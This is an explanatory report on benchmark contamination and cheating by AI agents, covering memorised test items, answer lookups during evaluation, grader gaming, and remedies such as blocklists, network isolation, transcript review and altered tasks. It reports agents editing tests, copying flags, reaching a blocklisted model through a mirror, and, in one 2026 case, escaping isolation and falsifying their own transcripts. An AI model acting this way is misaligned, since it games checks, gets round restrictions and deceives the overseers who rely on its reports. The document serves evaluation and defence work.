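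Some borrowed engineering tasks would suit this test well. Paknahad and colleagues print a design for the 2015 truss with 45 cross-sections, each with 150 possible values. If a base model were given the first ten and reproduced the other 35, the table was almost certainly in its training data. Allocators are less suitable because much of their code is standard.

### Rules that the task never stated

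Reciting test items is natural for a base model, which simply continues text, but a finished agent usually stops once it has answered. Qin and colleagues therefore replicated a study by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, looking for hidden test rules in agents' reasoning on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tests the agent can't see.

One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with no vocal ranges given. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it produced all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro produced rules that were tested but not given on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one (1.6%). When the researchers began each model's reasoning with a request to list its instructions, the rates across 66 tasks rose to 51.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 9.1% for Kimi K3.

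A gap of nine to one would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, but it could have causes other than memorization. Music textbooks give standard ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass, so a model trained on them could guess something close. A newer model might also be better at predicting what a test will check. And a language model classified which rules were hidden, so some of the cases may be mistakes.

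Schaeffer and Räuker found stronger evidence in their original study, where they edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule. A model that was only guessing sensible requirements should have followed the written instructions. The result also shows how recall can do harm in ordinary work, where an agent might follow a remembered specification instead of the customer's.

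### A score with the recited items marked wrong

Qin and colleagues also try to estimate how much the recited items contribute to a score. Their Anti-Hack score marks every recited item wrong and leaves the number of items unchanged. If *cᵢ* is 1 when the model answers item *i* correctly, and *lᵢ* is 1 when the model recited that item, then

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,(1 - l_i)$$

Across 20 benchmarks, the ERNIE model's average falls from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average falls only from 78.0 to 76.5.

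This would be the right correction if a model had no chance of solving an item without having seen it. The published figures suggest otherwise. They contain enough information to calculate the ERNIE model's accuracy separately for the items it recited and for the rest:

| Benchmark | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on recited items | Accuracy on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python) | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% | 100% |
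| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92% | 87% |

On HumanEval, an Anti-Hack score of 3.7 means that the model solved all six of the problems it didn't recite. Six problems are too few to prove anything, but the score clearly doesn't mean that the model can solve only 3.7% of such problems. On GSM8K, accuracy on the items the model didn't recite suggests that leakage raised the original score by about 5 points, but the Anti-Hack score is 74 points lower than the original.

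These calculations may err in the opposite direction. The model might have memorised the other items too without happening to recite them, in which case the comparison would hide much of the inflation. The Anti-Hack score can also correct too little, as it presumably does on HumanEval+, where the matching rule misses most of the memorised problems. It is best read as the score a model would keep if detected leaks earned no credit. The change in ranking is a good reason to distrust the ERNIE model's lead, but it doesn't establish that the model is the weakest of the four.

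### From exposure to inflation

Models can be exposed to a benchmark's source material in training without scoring measurably better on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests coding agents on requests from public software projects, nearly all of which are older than the models' training cutoffs. Given the first 40% of a block of changed code from the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 continued 15.1% of the blocks almost word for word. It did the same for 14.5% of other old blocks from the same projects, so it had memorised parts of the projects but not the benchmark in particular. None of the models with enough memorised projects to compare did measurably better on them, though the team cautions that there could still be a difference too small to detect.

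One way to look for inflation itself is to compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) makes this comparison for mathematics competitions. All three models scored higher on the older problems, and the gap was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 14.4%. But on some competitions the difference was mixed or reversed, probably because problems vary in difficulty from year to year. The comparison would be nearly useless for ISCSO, because it sets only one problem in most years and its trusses have no common scale of difficulty.

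Creating the contamination deliberately allows a cleaner experiment. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and tested them on the other half. At the team's estimate of the natural rate, about 4 such duplicates per 10,000 training items, scores on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points. In their other experiments, which used more duplicates, scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve. The gain on the unseen half reflects distributional contamination in Angulo and colleagues' sense, since the models had learned the style of the benchmark rather than its answers. Recall tests can miss this inflation entirely, because the models never saw the test questions and so can't recite them. The effect varied between benchmarks, though, and the team hasn't tested engineering tasks.

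If a model recites a long, unpredictable text that wasn't in its prompt, it has been exposed to that text or a copy of it. Failure to recite the text is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by training Qwen2.5-Math models further. One of those Qwen models could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, from the first 60% of the text. Anand found that the R1-Distill version could complete only 2.6%. The further training may have removed the benefit of having seen the problems, or it may only have stopped the model from reciting them. Most agents on public leaderboards also use heavily post-trained models, and outsiders usually can't access the base models.

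## Answers found during the evaluation itself

An agent that can open files and search the web can look up the answer while it works, so it doesn't need to have memorised it. This applies even to tasks written after the model's training cutoff.

Finding an answer during the evaluation is answer acquisition, and the 2015 truss shows how it differs from other ways of getting an undeserved score. If a model writes down a design it saw in training, that is training contamination. If the agent downloads the paper by Paknahad and colleagues during the test and copies its 45 cross-sections, that is answer acquisition. If it submits a poor design and makes the evaluator report a lower weight, that is grader gaming, because it exploits the evaluator without learning the answer or doing the task.

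Angulo and colleagues distinguish acquisition, in which an agent learns something about the answer, from grader gaming, in which it changes how the evaluator scores an answer that is already fixed. The distinction matters because builders prevent acquisition by keeping answers out of reach, but prevent grader gaming by fixing the evaluator. Neither term implies a motive, since an agent may read a solution file simply because it is in the folder.

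In some runs, an agent both learns the answers and exploits a narrow evaluator, for example by reading the hidden tests and then writing a program that works only for those cases. In open-ended tasks, the agent is supposed to learn from the evaluator's scores, so reading them does not count as acquisition. For these tasks, acquisition has to mean obtaining a good solution that the agent was supposed to find for itself.

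### Where agents find answers

The test environment can contain the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses old bugs from public software. If a task's files include the project's full version history, they also include the fix. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, found that one of its own configuration files contained the answer to a security task, and that agents had discovered it.

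CAISI then searched its old evaluation logs for such cases. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call answer acquisition "solution contamination" and report how often it or grader gaming led to a successful result:

| Benchmark | What agents did | Type | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Answer acquisition | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | Answer acquisition | 0.1% |
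| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or wrote code to suit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Like the truss tasks, Cybench's 40 tasks are borrowed. They come from capture-the-flag contests, in which people examine deliberately vulnerable software to find a secret string called the flag. Contestants often post walkthroughs afterwards, and some of these include the flag.

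The percentages are lower bounds, because the search for cases may have missed some. They also average over models of very different ability. According to CAISI, GPT-5 accounted for three of the four successful lookups on Cybench and o3 for the other, while older and weaker models had none. Both cases on SWE-bench Verified came from o3, so its rate was 0.4% of 498 tasks. Today's models are much better at searching, so these 2025 figures are a poor guide to how often models find answers this way now.

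Failed attempts were far more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the evaluator restores the tests before scoring.

### When a search finds the test

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, studied agents that search the web to answer questions. They define search-time contamination as a search that finds a page with the test question, or a near copy, together with its answer. They used Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, which are sets of difficult or factual questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the dataset itself, including the answers, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models.

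The abstract of *Search-Time Data Contamination* also mentions a difference of up to 20% on Humanity's Last Exam. This is presumably a relative difference, or one measured only on the affected questions, because those make up 3% of the benchmark and can change the overall score by at most 3 points.

Accuracy on the contaminated questions fell when the team blocked Hugging Face. A news summary, *Search-capable AI agents may cheat on benchmark tests*, reports a drop of about 15%, which would lower the score on the whole benchmark by at most half a point. The drop may be small because the agents could answer many of these questions anyway. They may also have found the answers elsewhere, and the team's further experiments suggest that Hugging Face was not the only source.

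*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leak. At the mildest level, the search results include a URL that names the benchmark or the question. At the next, the agent finds the material behind the question, such as the article it was based on. At the most serious, the agent finds the answer itself. The mildest level is a useful warning but weak evidence that the score changed, since the agent may never open the page.

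For borrowed engineering tasks, the main danger during evaluation, as in training, is the original material, which often contains the answer. A student's allocator on GitHub and a paper about the 2015 truss don't mention Frontier-Eng, so searching the agent's logs for the benchmark's name would miss both.

### Why a benchmark's authors can't rule it out

A benchmark builder can in principle check once whether a particular model was trained on a task's solution. Whether an agent finds the solution during the evaluation also depends on the harness, the network settings and what is online that day. Suppose two laboratories give the same model the same truss problem, but only one leaves the network on, and its agent finds the paper containing the solution. Only that laboratory's score is contaminated, although both used the same benchmark. Publishing a new task prevents this only until someone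 posts the solution online.

Angulo and colleagues conclude that acquisition is a property of a single run. A benchmark's authors therefore can't certify that their tasks are free of it, and whoever runs the test has to report the conditions. The benchmark's authors still bear much of the responsibility for leftover files, because they can remove solutions from everything they distribute. But they can't inspect the files that a laboratory adds when it installs the benchmark.

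Few evaluators seem to report these conditions. In the audit of 41 documents described earlier, 21 of those counted in the results covered evaluations in which the model could reach information outside its own weights. Only one of the 21 stated a specific control, such as turning off the network or reviewing transcripts. However, the coders often disagreed about this item, and the share stating a control could be anywhere from 0% to 45%, depending on how the disputed cases are settled. The audit is therefore weaker evidence of poor reporting than the single case suggests.

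### How agents obtained the flag in security contests

A flag is graded only as right or wrong, so the score doesn't show how the agent got it. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) reviewed the logs of 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges. The agents used six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

An AI judge identified the first step, if any, at which the agent really exploited the target. The researchers then compared this with the point at which the flag first appeared. A flag that appeared after the exploit counted as a genuine solve. If the flag came from the target without any exploit, they counted it as exposed. Humans reviewed the flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning. The published counts for the 1,056 recovered flags work out roughly as follows:

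| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Read it where it was exposed | 151 | 14.3% |
| Worked it out by reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Remembered it from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked it up elsewhere | 8 | 0.8% |
| Guessed it, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The agents read exposed flags about nine times as often as they remembered flags or looked them up. Lookups may have been rare partly because of how these agents worked. In CTFusion, another security benchmark that the paper cites, adding web search nearly doubled an agent's score.

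One of the lookups shows how a broken test can encourage an agent to look for the answer elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the server it was supposed to investigate, so it found a walkthrough in the contest organisers' public files and read the flag there. The benchmark recorded a success, even though the agent couldn't have done the task as intended.

The 151 exposed flags are harder to interpret because the counts don't separate flags that were just as easy to read in the original contest from flags exposed during its conversion into a benchmark. In the first case, the human contestants had the same shortcut, and the challenge was easier than its designers thought. In the second, the comparison with humans no longer holds. A builder could distinguish the two by comparing the benchmark's files with the original ones.

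The judge's labels are fairly reliable. Security researchers checked a sample of 92 flags and agreed with 93.5% of the genuine-solve labels and 86.7% of the exposure labels, though the second figure apparently comes from only 15 flags. If both rates held throughout, about 20 of the 151 flags labelled exposures would be genuine solves, and about 50 of those labelled genuine solves would not be.

Milner and colleagues also recalculated the scores, counting only flags that followed an attack. Every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%, which must mean percentage points given the totals, and the models' ranking changed considerably. This seems too strict a correction for acquisition, because the agents worked out about 40% of the removed flags by reasoning, which is not cheating.

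The results also differ sharply from CAISI's. On Cybench, agents recovered the flag in roughly 36% of attempts, and 31% of those recoveries involved neither an attack nor valid reasoning. That is about 11% of all attempts, compared with CAISI's 0.3%. Newer models may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from different definitions, because CAISI's figure covers only answers and walkthroughs found online.

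### From a reachable answer to a misleading score

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, give a stricter test of when a shortcut matters. The test must have made a shortcut available, the agent must have used it, and the evaluator must have given credit for the result. A solution file that the agent never uses doesn't spoil the run. Where a comparison is possible, they measure the effect as

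$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

Here *S*<sub>exploit</sub> is the score with the shortcut and *S*<sub>intended</sub> is the score on the same task without it.

They applied this to 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks. In their paired comparisons, *G* ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, which is very large if the scores run from 0 to 1. But the comparisons cover only tasks where the team had found a shortcut, so they don't show how much a typical benchmark score is inflated.

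One of the audit's examples closely resembles the job-shop problem. The task was to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The agent submitted a published network of 60 comparisons and got full marks, with no sign in the log that it had searched for one. The audit classes this as use of an exposed answer source. If the agent recalled the network from memory, though, this is training contamination, and turning off internet access would not have prevented it.

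### Two odd scores in Frontier-Eng

A table of raw scores can indicate where to look for these problems. Two entries in *Frontier-Eng* stand out, and both belong to GPT-5.4.

The first is the perfect score of 1 on predict_modality, the biology task described earlier, where seven of the nine models never beat the baseline. The score is the mean of a correlation score and an error score, so a 1 normally requires predictions that match the measurements perfectly. The evaluator downloads the true measurements from a fixed web address, which makes them hard for an agent to tamper with, but a candidate program with network access might be able to download them too.

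The other is FlashAttention, where the agent writes a fast GPU program for a calculation that language models use constantly. GPT-5.4 scored 182,687, about 150 times the next score of 1,219. The score is 10⁹ divided by the average running time in nanoseconds, so GPT-5.4's program apparently took 5.5 microseconds and the runner-up's took 820. Just starting a program on a GPU usually takes a few microseconds, which leaves very little time for the calculation.

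There are several possible explanations:

| Possible cause | Biology task | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Answer acquisition | The program downloaded the true measurements | The program copied a fast published solution, though this would hardly explain a factor of 150 |
| Grader gaming | The program interfered with the comparison | The program did the work when checked but not when timed |
| Faulty evaluator | It compared the true data with itself | It stopped the clock before the GPU had finished |
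| Difference in the rerun | The data or scoring code had changed | The hardware or test sizes had changed |
| Reporting mistake | Somebody entered a rescaled value | Somebody used the wrong unit |
| Real improvement | Very unlikely, because the measurements are noisy | Unlikely at 150 times the next score |

Einsia AI tested GPT-5.4 again on all 47 tasks and replaced its scores, while the other eight models kept their original ones. The team says the protocol was the same, but GPT-5.4 moved from the lower part of the ranking to the top, which is a large change to attribute to chance alone.

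GPT-5.4 also has perfect scores of 1 or 100 on at least five other tasks where no other model reached the maximum. In one, focusing light at several depths, the next best score was 0.72. This suggests a cause that several tasks share, such as a change in how the team calculated or reported the scores. But it can't have affected every task, because GPT-5.4 never improved on the baseline in either truss task.

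A faster GPU doesn't explain the FlashAttention result very well. Much faster hardware should also have raised the score on TriMul, another GPU task, but GPT-5.4 scored 47.9 there against a baseline of 47.1. The team could still have used different machines for different tasks.

The table alone doesn't prove any of these explanations. Reading the two winning programs would probably resolve most of the uncertainty, because a download or a skipped calculation should be visible in the code. If the code looks legitimate, somebody could rerun it with the original evaluator.

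### Blocklists and network isolation

A blocklist lets the agent use the web but stops it from visiting pages known to contain answers. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in its benchmark, BOTTLED. Each agent has to process millions of items cheaply, for example by deciding which of 5.6 million documents an AI wrote. The agent may need the web to download software and small models, but a proxy that carries all its web traffic blocks pages that host the answers or models trained on them.

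The team then had an AI judge audit the full logs, files and web requests from all 60 runs, and it found one contaminated run. In that run, the agent couldn't get a detector from Hugging Face, so it downloaded one from a mirror site that wasn't on the blocklist. The detector's training data included part of the benchmark. The run scored 0.857 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same model's two clean runs averaged 0.742. The team extended the blocklist and replaced the run.

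One leak in 60 is a decent result, but the audit has limits. A run could pass even if the agent had obtained the answers, as long as the judge was certain that the agent hadn't used them. The contaminated run was also easy to catch, because the agent described the download in its final summary. The team reports no test of the judge on runs with known contamination, so we don't know how many leaks it would miss. Adding a few such runs to the audit would be an easy way to estimate this.

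Blocklists are likely to work less well for borrowed engineering tasks than for datasets. A dataset may have one official site and a few mirrors, but solutions to MallocLab are scattered across many students' accounts.

Turning off the network prevents web lookups more reliably, but it doesn't remove leftover files and can break tasks that need extra software. CAISI left the internet on for SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the packages they needed. o3 used a package installer to get a newer version of the library it was repairing, in which the bug was already fixed. A builder could prevent this by installing everything beforehand or by offering only package versions from before the fix.

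Isolating the agent from the web also changes what the test measures. Engineers look things up all the time, so an agent's score without the web may underestimate what it can do in ordinary work. That score is suitable for a claim about designing trusses unaided, but to support a claim about usefulness to an engineering firm, it would be better to allow the web and choose a problem whose solution isn't there.

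Telling the agent not to look for answers is a much weaker safeguard. Hamin and Edelman recommend putting clear rules in the task prompt, which at least make it plain what counts as cheating. Angulo and colleagues don't count such instructions as a control, because the test would then depend on the tested system obeying them. The contaminated BOTTLED run supports their view. The proxy's message for blocked pages told agents not to get around the restriction, but the agent in that run went to a mirror anyway.

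### Reading the transcripts

Transcript review can catch what the barriers miss, but there are usually far too many transcripts for people to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system with three AI reviewers. Each reviewer gets the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark and information about the intended solution, then rates its confidence in each finding from 1 to 10. CAISI keeps findings with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

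Searching for suspicious commands is not a good substitute. Milner and colleagues tried a simple detector that checked which command first produced the flag. It marked 28.2% of the flags that followed a real attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, depending on what came before it.

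Angulo and colleagues also suggest planting a marker in the answer key to identify copied answers. In an engineering task, this could be a harmless but unnecessary detail in the reference design, such as one bar slightly thicker than it needs to be. An agent that submitted a design with the same detail would almost certainly have seen the answer key. This wouldn't detect solutions copied from elsewhere on the web, but it doesn't rely on the agent's transcript, which a very capable agent might falsify. In July 2026, agents in a cyber evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and falsified parts of their own transcripts.

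## New, altered and withheld tasks as remedies

Blocking the network can prevent an agent from looking up answers during a test, and reading transcripts can reveal when it does, but neither helps if the answers were in the model's training data. To deal with that, benchmark builders have to use new tasks, alter old ones, or keep tasks off the public web.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What remains possible | Main cost |
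|---|---|---|---|
| Live competition | Recalling or looking up a solution | Recalling a general method | Nobody can repeat the test |
| Newly written task | Recalling or looking up a solution, until somebody publishes one | Recalling a general method | Days of expert work |
| Altered task | Submitting the old solution unchanged | Adapting the old solution | New best-known values, and no human results |
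| Withheld task | Training on the benchmark's own files | Training on whatever the task came from | Outsiders can't check the task |

### Entering agents in a live competition

Nobody has published solutions to a competition that is still running, so agents can have full web access, as human contestants do.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) entered agents in five live capture-the-flag contests in 2025. It ran each of three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with two harnesses. Each agent had three attempts at a challenge and could spend about $3 per attempt. The same six combinations also tried 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which reuses contests from 2017 to 2023. On average, they solved 14.4% of the reused challenges and 6.3% of the live ones.

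These models are long out of date, so we can't infer much about current agents from the percentages. The gap between the percentages is more interesting, but we can't attribute all of it to contamination. The live challenges may have been harder, which would produce a gap even for an agent that remembered nothing. Lee and colleagues compared the difficulty weights that the website CTFtime gives to contests and found them broadly similar. But each weight describes a whole event, and they call it a coarse measure. It would be better to compare only challenges that similar shares of human teams solved, although the teams also differ between contests.

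Lee and colleagues also tried to isolate contamination by instructing the agent not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" about the challenge and to rely on its own reasoning. On the reused challenges, two models then solved 35 of 360 instead of 49. The team attributes much of this drop to remembered solutions, but the instruction may also have discouraged agents from using ordinary security knowledge, and a difference of 14 could be due to chance. Giving the same instruction in the live contests would have been a good control, because agents had nothing to recall there and any drop would have come from the instruction itself.

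Some evidence also suggests that memory isn't the main cause. *Reveree* (2026) tests agents on reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Its builders renamed and paraphrased the challenges and found that models recalled very little from NYU's contests, although they could recall flags from another contest, picoCTF, when given only the description. The two experiments cover different sets of challenges, so this doesn't refute Lee and colleagues, but it makes a difference in difficulty a more plausible explanation.

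The evidence on looking up answers is much firmer. With web search, one harness's solve rate on the reused challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Those rates would correspond to 68 and 130 solves out of 540, a gain of about 62. The team found 71 cases of cheating in the logs, 63 of which involved copying the flag directly. Cheating could explain the whole rise if nearly all of these cases succeeded on challenges the agent would otherwise have failed. One agent installed the benchmark's own Python package and got it to print the flag.

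### What a live test asks of the organisers

Each account in such a contest appears as a team on the public scoreboard. If every agent had its own account, the agents would push human teams down the ranking. If they shared one account, a challenge would appear solved to all of them as soon as one agent solved it.

CTFusion gets around this with a proxy between the agents and the contest. All the agents share one account, but the proxy records separately what each has solved. It passes on the first correct flag for each challenge, then checks later submissions itself. Until it has that flag, it has nothing to check guesses against, so wrong ones presumably still reach the organisers.

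The organisers still have an AI team on their scoreboard. It gets credit for every challenge that any of its agents solved, so it could rank higher than any of them would alone. Somebody has to decide whether the team counts in the ranking and whether it can win anything. The organisers also have to give programs access to the contest. CTFusion works only with the CTFd platform, which hosted at least 45 of the 192 online contests in the first eight months of 2025.

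A live test is also hard to repeat. Lee and colleagues did not have time for the repeated runs needed for reliable confidence intervals. Their percentages imply 176 live challenges, of which three of the six combinations of model and harness solved nine each. They report that the three models ranked in the same order on live and reused challenges, but with one of the two harnesses, the first and last models were only one live challenge apart.

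Once a live contest ends, its challenges are as exposed as any others, so a model released the next year can't be tested on them under the same conditions. Live contests are therefore useful for checking a claim at one point in time but poor for tracking progress. Live testing would be even slower in structural engineering, because ISCSO sets only one problem in most years.

### Writing new tasks

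Benchmark builders can commission tasks instead of waiting for a contest. DeepSWE, a benchmark from Datacurve, has 113 programming tasks set in 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the tasks are written from scratch and "never upstreamed", meaning nobody submits the solutions to the projects. A model may have been trained on the surrounding public code, but the projects' histories don't contain the answers.

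This takes a lot of work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* gives 40 hours per task as a minimum for its maintainers. At that rate, 113 tasks would take 4,520 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person.

The tasks also don't stay new. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026) has been on a public hub since 30 May 2026, so any model with a later training cutoff may have been trained on it. *TensorBench* (2026), another coding benchmark, warns that task descriptions, tests, records of agents' runs and successful patches can end up in later training data. A claim that a task was new to a model therefore needs both the date the task went public and the model's training cutoff.

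### Altering a schedule or a truss

Altering a task is cheaper. The builder keeps the problem and the evaluator but changes something that the old solution depends on.

In the small job shop described earlier, the best schedule took 7 hours, with the cutter taking the jobs in the order B, A, C and the drill taking them in the order C, B, A. If job B needs the cutter for 4 hours instead of 1, and job A needs the drill for 5 hours instead of 2, the remembered order takes 13 hours. The order that used to be the worse of the two, with A before B on both machines, now takes 12. No schedule is shorter, because neither A nor B can reach the drill before hour 3 and together they need it for 9 hours.

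With a target of 12, the remembered schedule scores 92.3 and the optimal one 100. If the builder forgot to update the target from 7, the optimal schedule would score 58.3. The same mistake can also make a task too easy. If the builder's only change had been to shorten B's drilling from 4 hours to 2, the optimum would be 6 hours, but a 7-hour schedule would also get full marks against the old target.

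Small changes to the durations offer surprisingly little protection. Under a fixed order, the makespan is the length of the longest chain of operations that wait for one another. If no duration changes by more than a fraction *p*, the length of every chain changes by at most the same fraction, so an order that used to be optimal still earns

$$\text{score} \ \ge\ 100 \times \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

If the operation times in Taillard's instances change by up to 5%, a remembered optimal order still scores at least 90.5, about the same as the best model's average on the original instances (90.8). A benchmark builder would do better to change which machine each operation needs, because the remembered orders were worked out for different routes.

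A truss needs similar care, because if the benchmark builder doubles every load, an agent can double every cross-section of the remembered design and get the same stresses and displacements. The design still works unless a bar exceeds the maximum size. Moving the loads is better. On the 2015 contest truss, moving the three loads from the right to the middle, at 800, 1,000 and 1,200 inches, raises the theoretical minimum weight from about 2,716 to 4,268 lb, by the same calculation as before.

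The students' winning design weighed 3,861 lb, which nobody could match on the altered truss, so even a perfect agent would appear to have done at least 10% worse than the students. The benchmark's builder therefore has to run a strong optimiser on the altered problem and use the result as the new best-known value. For a large scheduling problem, the optimiser may not find the true optimum, so the builder should also publish a lower bound and the optimiser's computing time.

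RSI-Bench avoids the need for a best-known value. In its task of sizing the bars of a transmission tower, the score is the weight of the agent's design as a percentage of the baseline design's weight, averaged over hidden instances. A benchmark builder can compute the baseline for any new tower automatically, but a score of 70 doesn't show how much further the weight could fall.

### What a drop on altered tasks means

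MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, applies this idea to programming. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests and reference solutions to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

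The drops are probably too large to be just noise. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, compared a small model's results on 98 coding tasks with and without a memory aid. In a separate check with two identical runs, 19% of the tasks switched between solved and unsolved. With that much noise, the comparison on 98 tasks could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. The MaxxBench replication used slightly fewer tasks but averaged over four trials per original task and two per altered one. The unequal trial counts don't bias the comparison, but they make the altered score less certain than the original.

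It is harder to tell whether the drops show memorisation, because an altered task may have one more requirement than the original, which gives agents another chance to fail. If the changes made agents fail in just under a fifth of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, the drops would appear without any memorisation.

The two models lost almost the same share of their scores, 18% and 19%, as we'd expect if the changes had made the tasks harder for all models. If memorisation were the main cause, Kimi K3.1 Pro should arguably have lost clearly more than DeepSeek, because its answers on Terminal-Bench seemed to draw on hidden test rules. This is only weak evidence against memorisation as the main cause, since both models could have memorised the tasks equally well.

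A third possibility is that the agent follows habit instead of the instructions, for example by writing a filename in the usual style when the instructions specify a different one. This is a real weakness in a programmer, but it isn't contamination. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), which studies how code models react to small changes in a prompt, treats high sensitivity to those changes as a sign of either memorisation or brittle understanding.

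A control group of models would separate memory from difficulty. Any model with a training cutoff before 30 May 2026 is very unlikely to have seen DeepSWE's tasks. If such a model also does worse on the altered versions, the changes must have made the tasks harder or exposed a brittle habit. The effect of exposure is then roughly

$$M = (S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{altered}})_{\text{exposed}} - (S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{altered}})_{\text{unexposed}}$$

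Suppose an exposed model drops by 16 points on the altered tasks and an unexposed one drops by 10. Memorisation could then account for about 6 points. But older models tend to be weaker, and a weak model may cope worse with any change, so using several unexposed models of different strengths would be safer. Another option is to write new tasks in two versions, with and without the same kinds of changes, and test today's models on both before publishing either.

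The tester should also rerun the original tasks. *Reveree* measures the effect of its paraphrases only on challenges that a model had solved in its first run. Some of those solves were lucky, so the score would probably fall somewhat on a second run even with the original wording. The finding that models still solved most of the paraphrased challenges is therefore more convincing, but the measured drops overstate the effect of paraphrasing.

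### Testing whether rewriting works

A milder alteration is to reword a task and keep its answer. When Chan and colleagues disguised Kaggle's competitions in this way, GPT-4o's medal rate hardly changed, but nobody knew how much the model had already memorised. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, avoided that problem by deliberately contaminating models.

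They began with ten models that had passed three tests for existing contamination. They recorded which questions each model answered correctly on five benchmarks, before and after rewriting the questions. Then they trained the models on the original questions and tested them on the rewritten ones. Altogether they tried 20 rewriting methods and measured two things:

$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - H(\text{clean model on original},\ \text{clean model on rewritten})$$

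$$\text{Resistance} = 1 - H(\text{clean model on rewritten},\ \text{contaminated model on rewritten})$$

Here *H* is the share of questions on which the two results differ. High fidelity means each rewritten question is about as hard for the same model as its original. High resistance means training on the originals made little difference.

These are some of the averages for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, after a mild dose of contamination:

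| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Combine six kinds of rewriting | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| Write a related question that requires analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 |

Training on the original questions changed the result on 11.8% of them, and replacing words with synonyms only lowered that figure to 11.2%. None of the 16 methods that kept a question's meaning resisted contamination significantly better than leaving the question unchanged on every benchmark where the team tried it. The four methods that produced a different question improved resistance on both benchmarks where the team tried them, but their fidelity was low.

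Sun and colleagues conclude that no existing method achieves both high fidelity and strong resistance to contamination. Resistance matters more for borrowed engineering tasks. Low fidelity means that old results no longer apply, and a benchmark builder who changes the loads on a truss has already accepted that. The team acknowledges that low fidelity doesn't by itself make the new questions bad.

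Altered tasks can contain errors, which is a reason to check them by hand. One automatic rewrite specified that the question "At what age can you vote?" was about the United States, which made the official answer wrong. Leaving an old makespan in the evaluator of an altered job shop problem is the same kind of mistake.

The experiments tested fairly small models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, on questions rather than agent tasks. A larger model might apply what it has memorized to a reworded task more easily, so the results may overstate how well light rewriting works. People keep trying to rewrite questions because creating new ones costs far more. Sun and colleagues cite a cost of over $120,000 for the 448 questions of GPQA, or about $270 each.

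### Keeping tasks or instances private

A withheld task is one whose text and solution stay off the public web. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) withholds its tests of professional work such as investment banking and law. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, so the material behind the tasks isn't public either. This protects against derivative contamination, whereas a secret copy of the 2015 truss problem would still be exposed to it because the original is public.

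Withheld tasks can't be kept completely secret when the model being tested runs on its developer's servers. Testers have to send the tasks to those servers, so the benchmark's builder has to trust the developer not to train on them.

For many engineering tasks, the benchmark builder needs to hide only the numbers. Taillard generated his job-shop scheduling instances with a random-number generator and printed the seeds, or starting numbers, in his paper. A builder could run the same generator with a secret seed to get an instance of the same size that nobody has solved. The agent would submit a scheduling program, and the evaluator would run it on the hidden instance. Remembering a method such as tabu search would still help the agent, but a schedule memorized from a published instance would be nearly useless.

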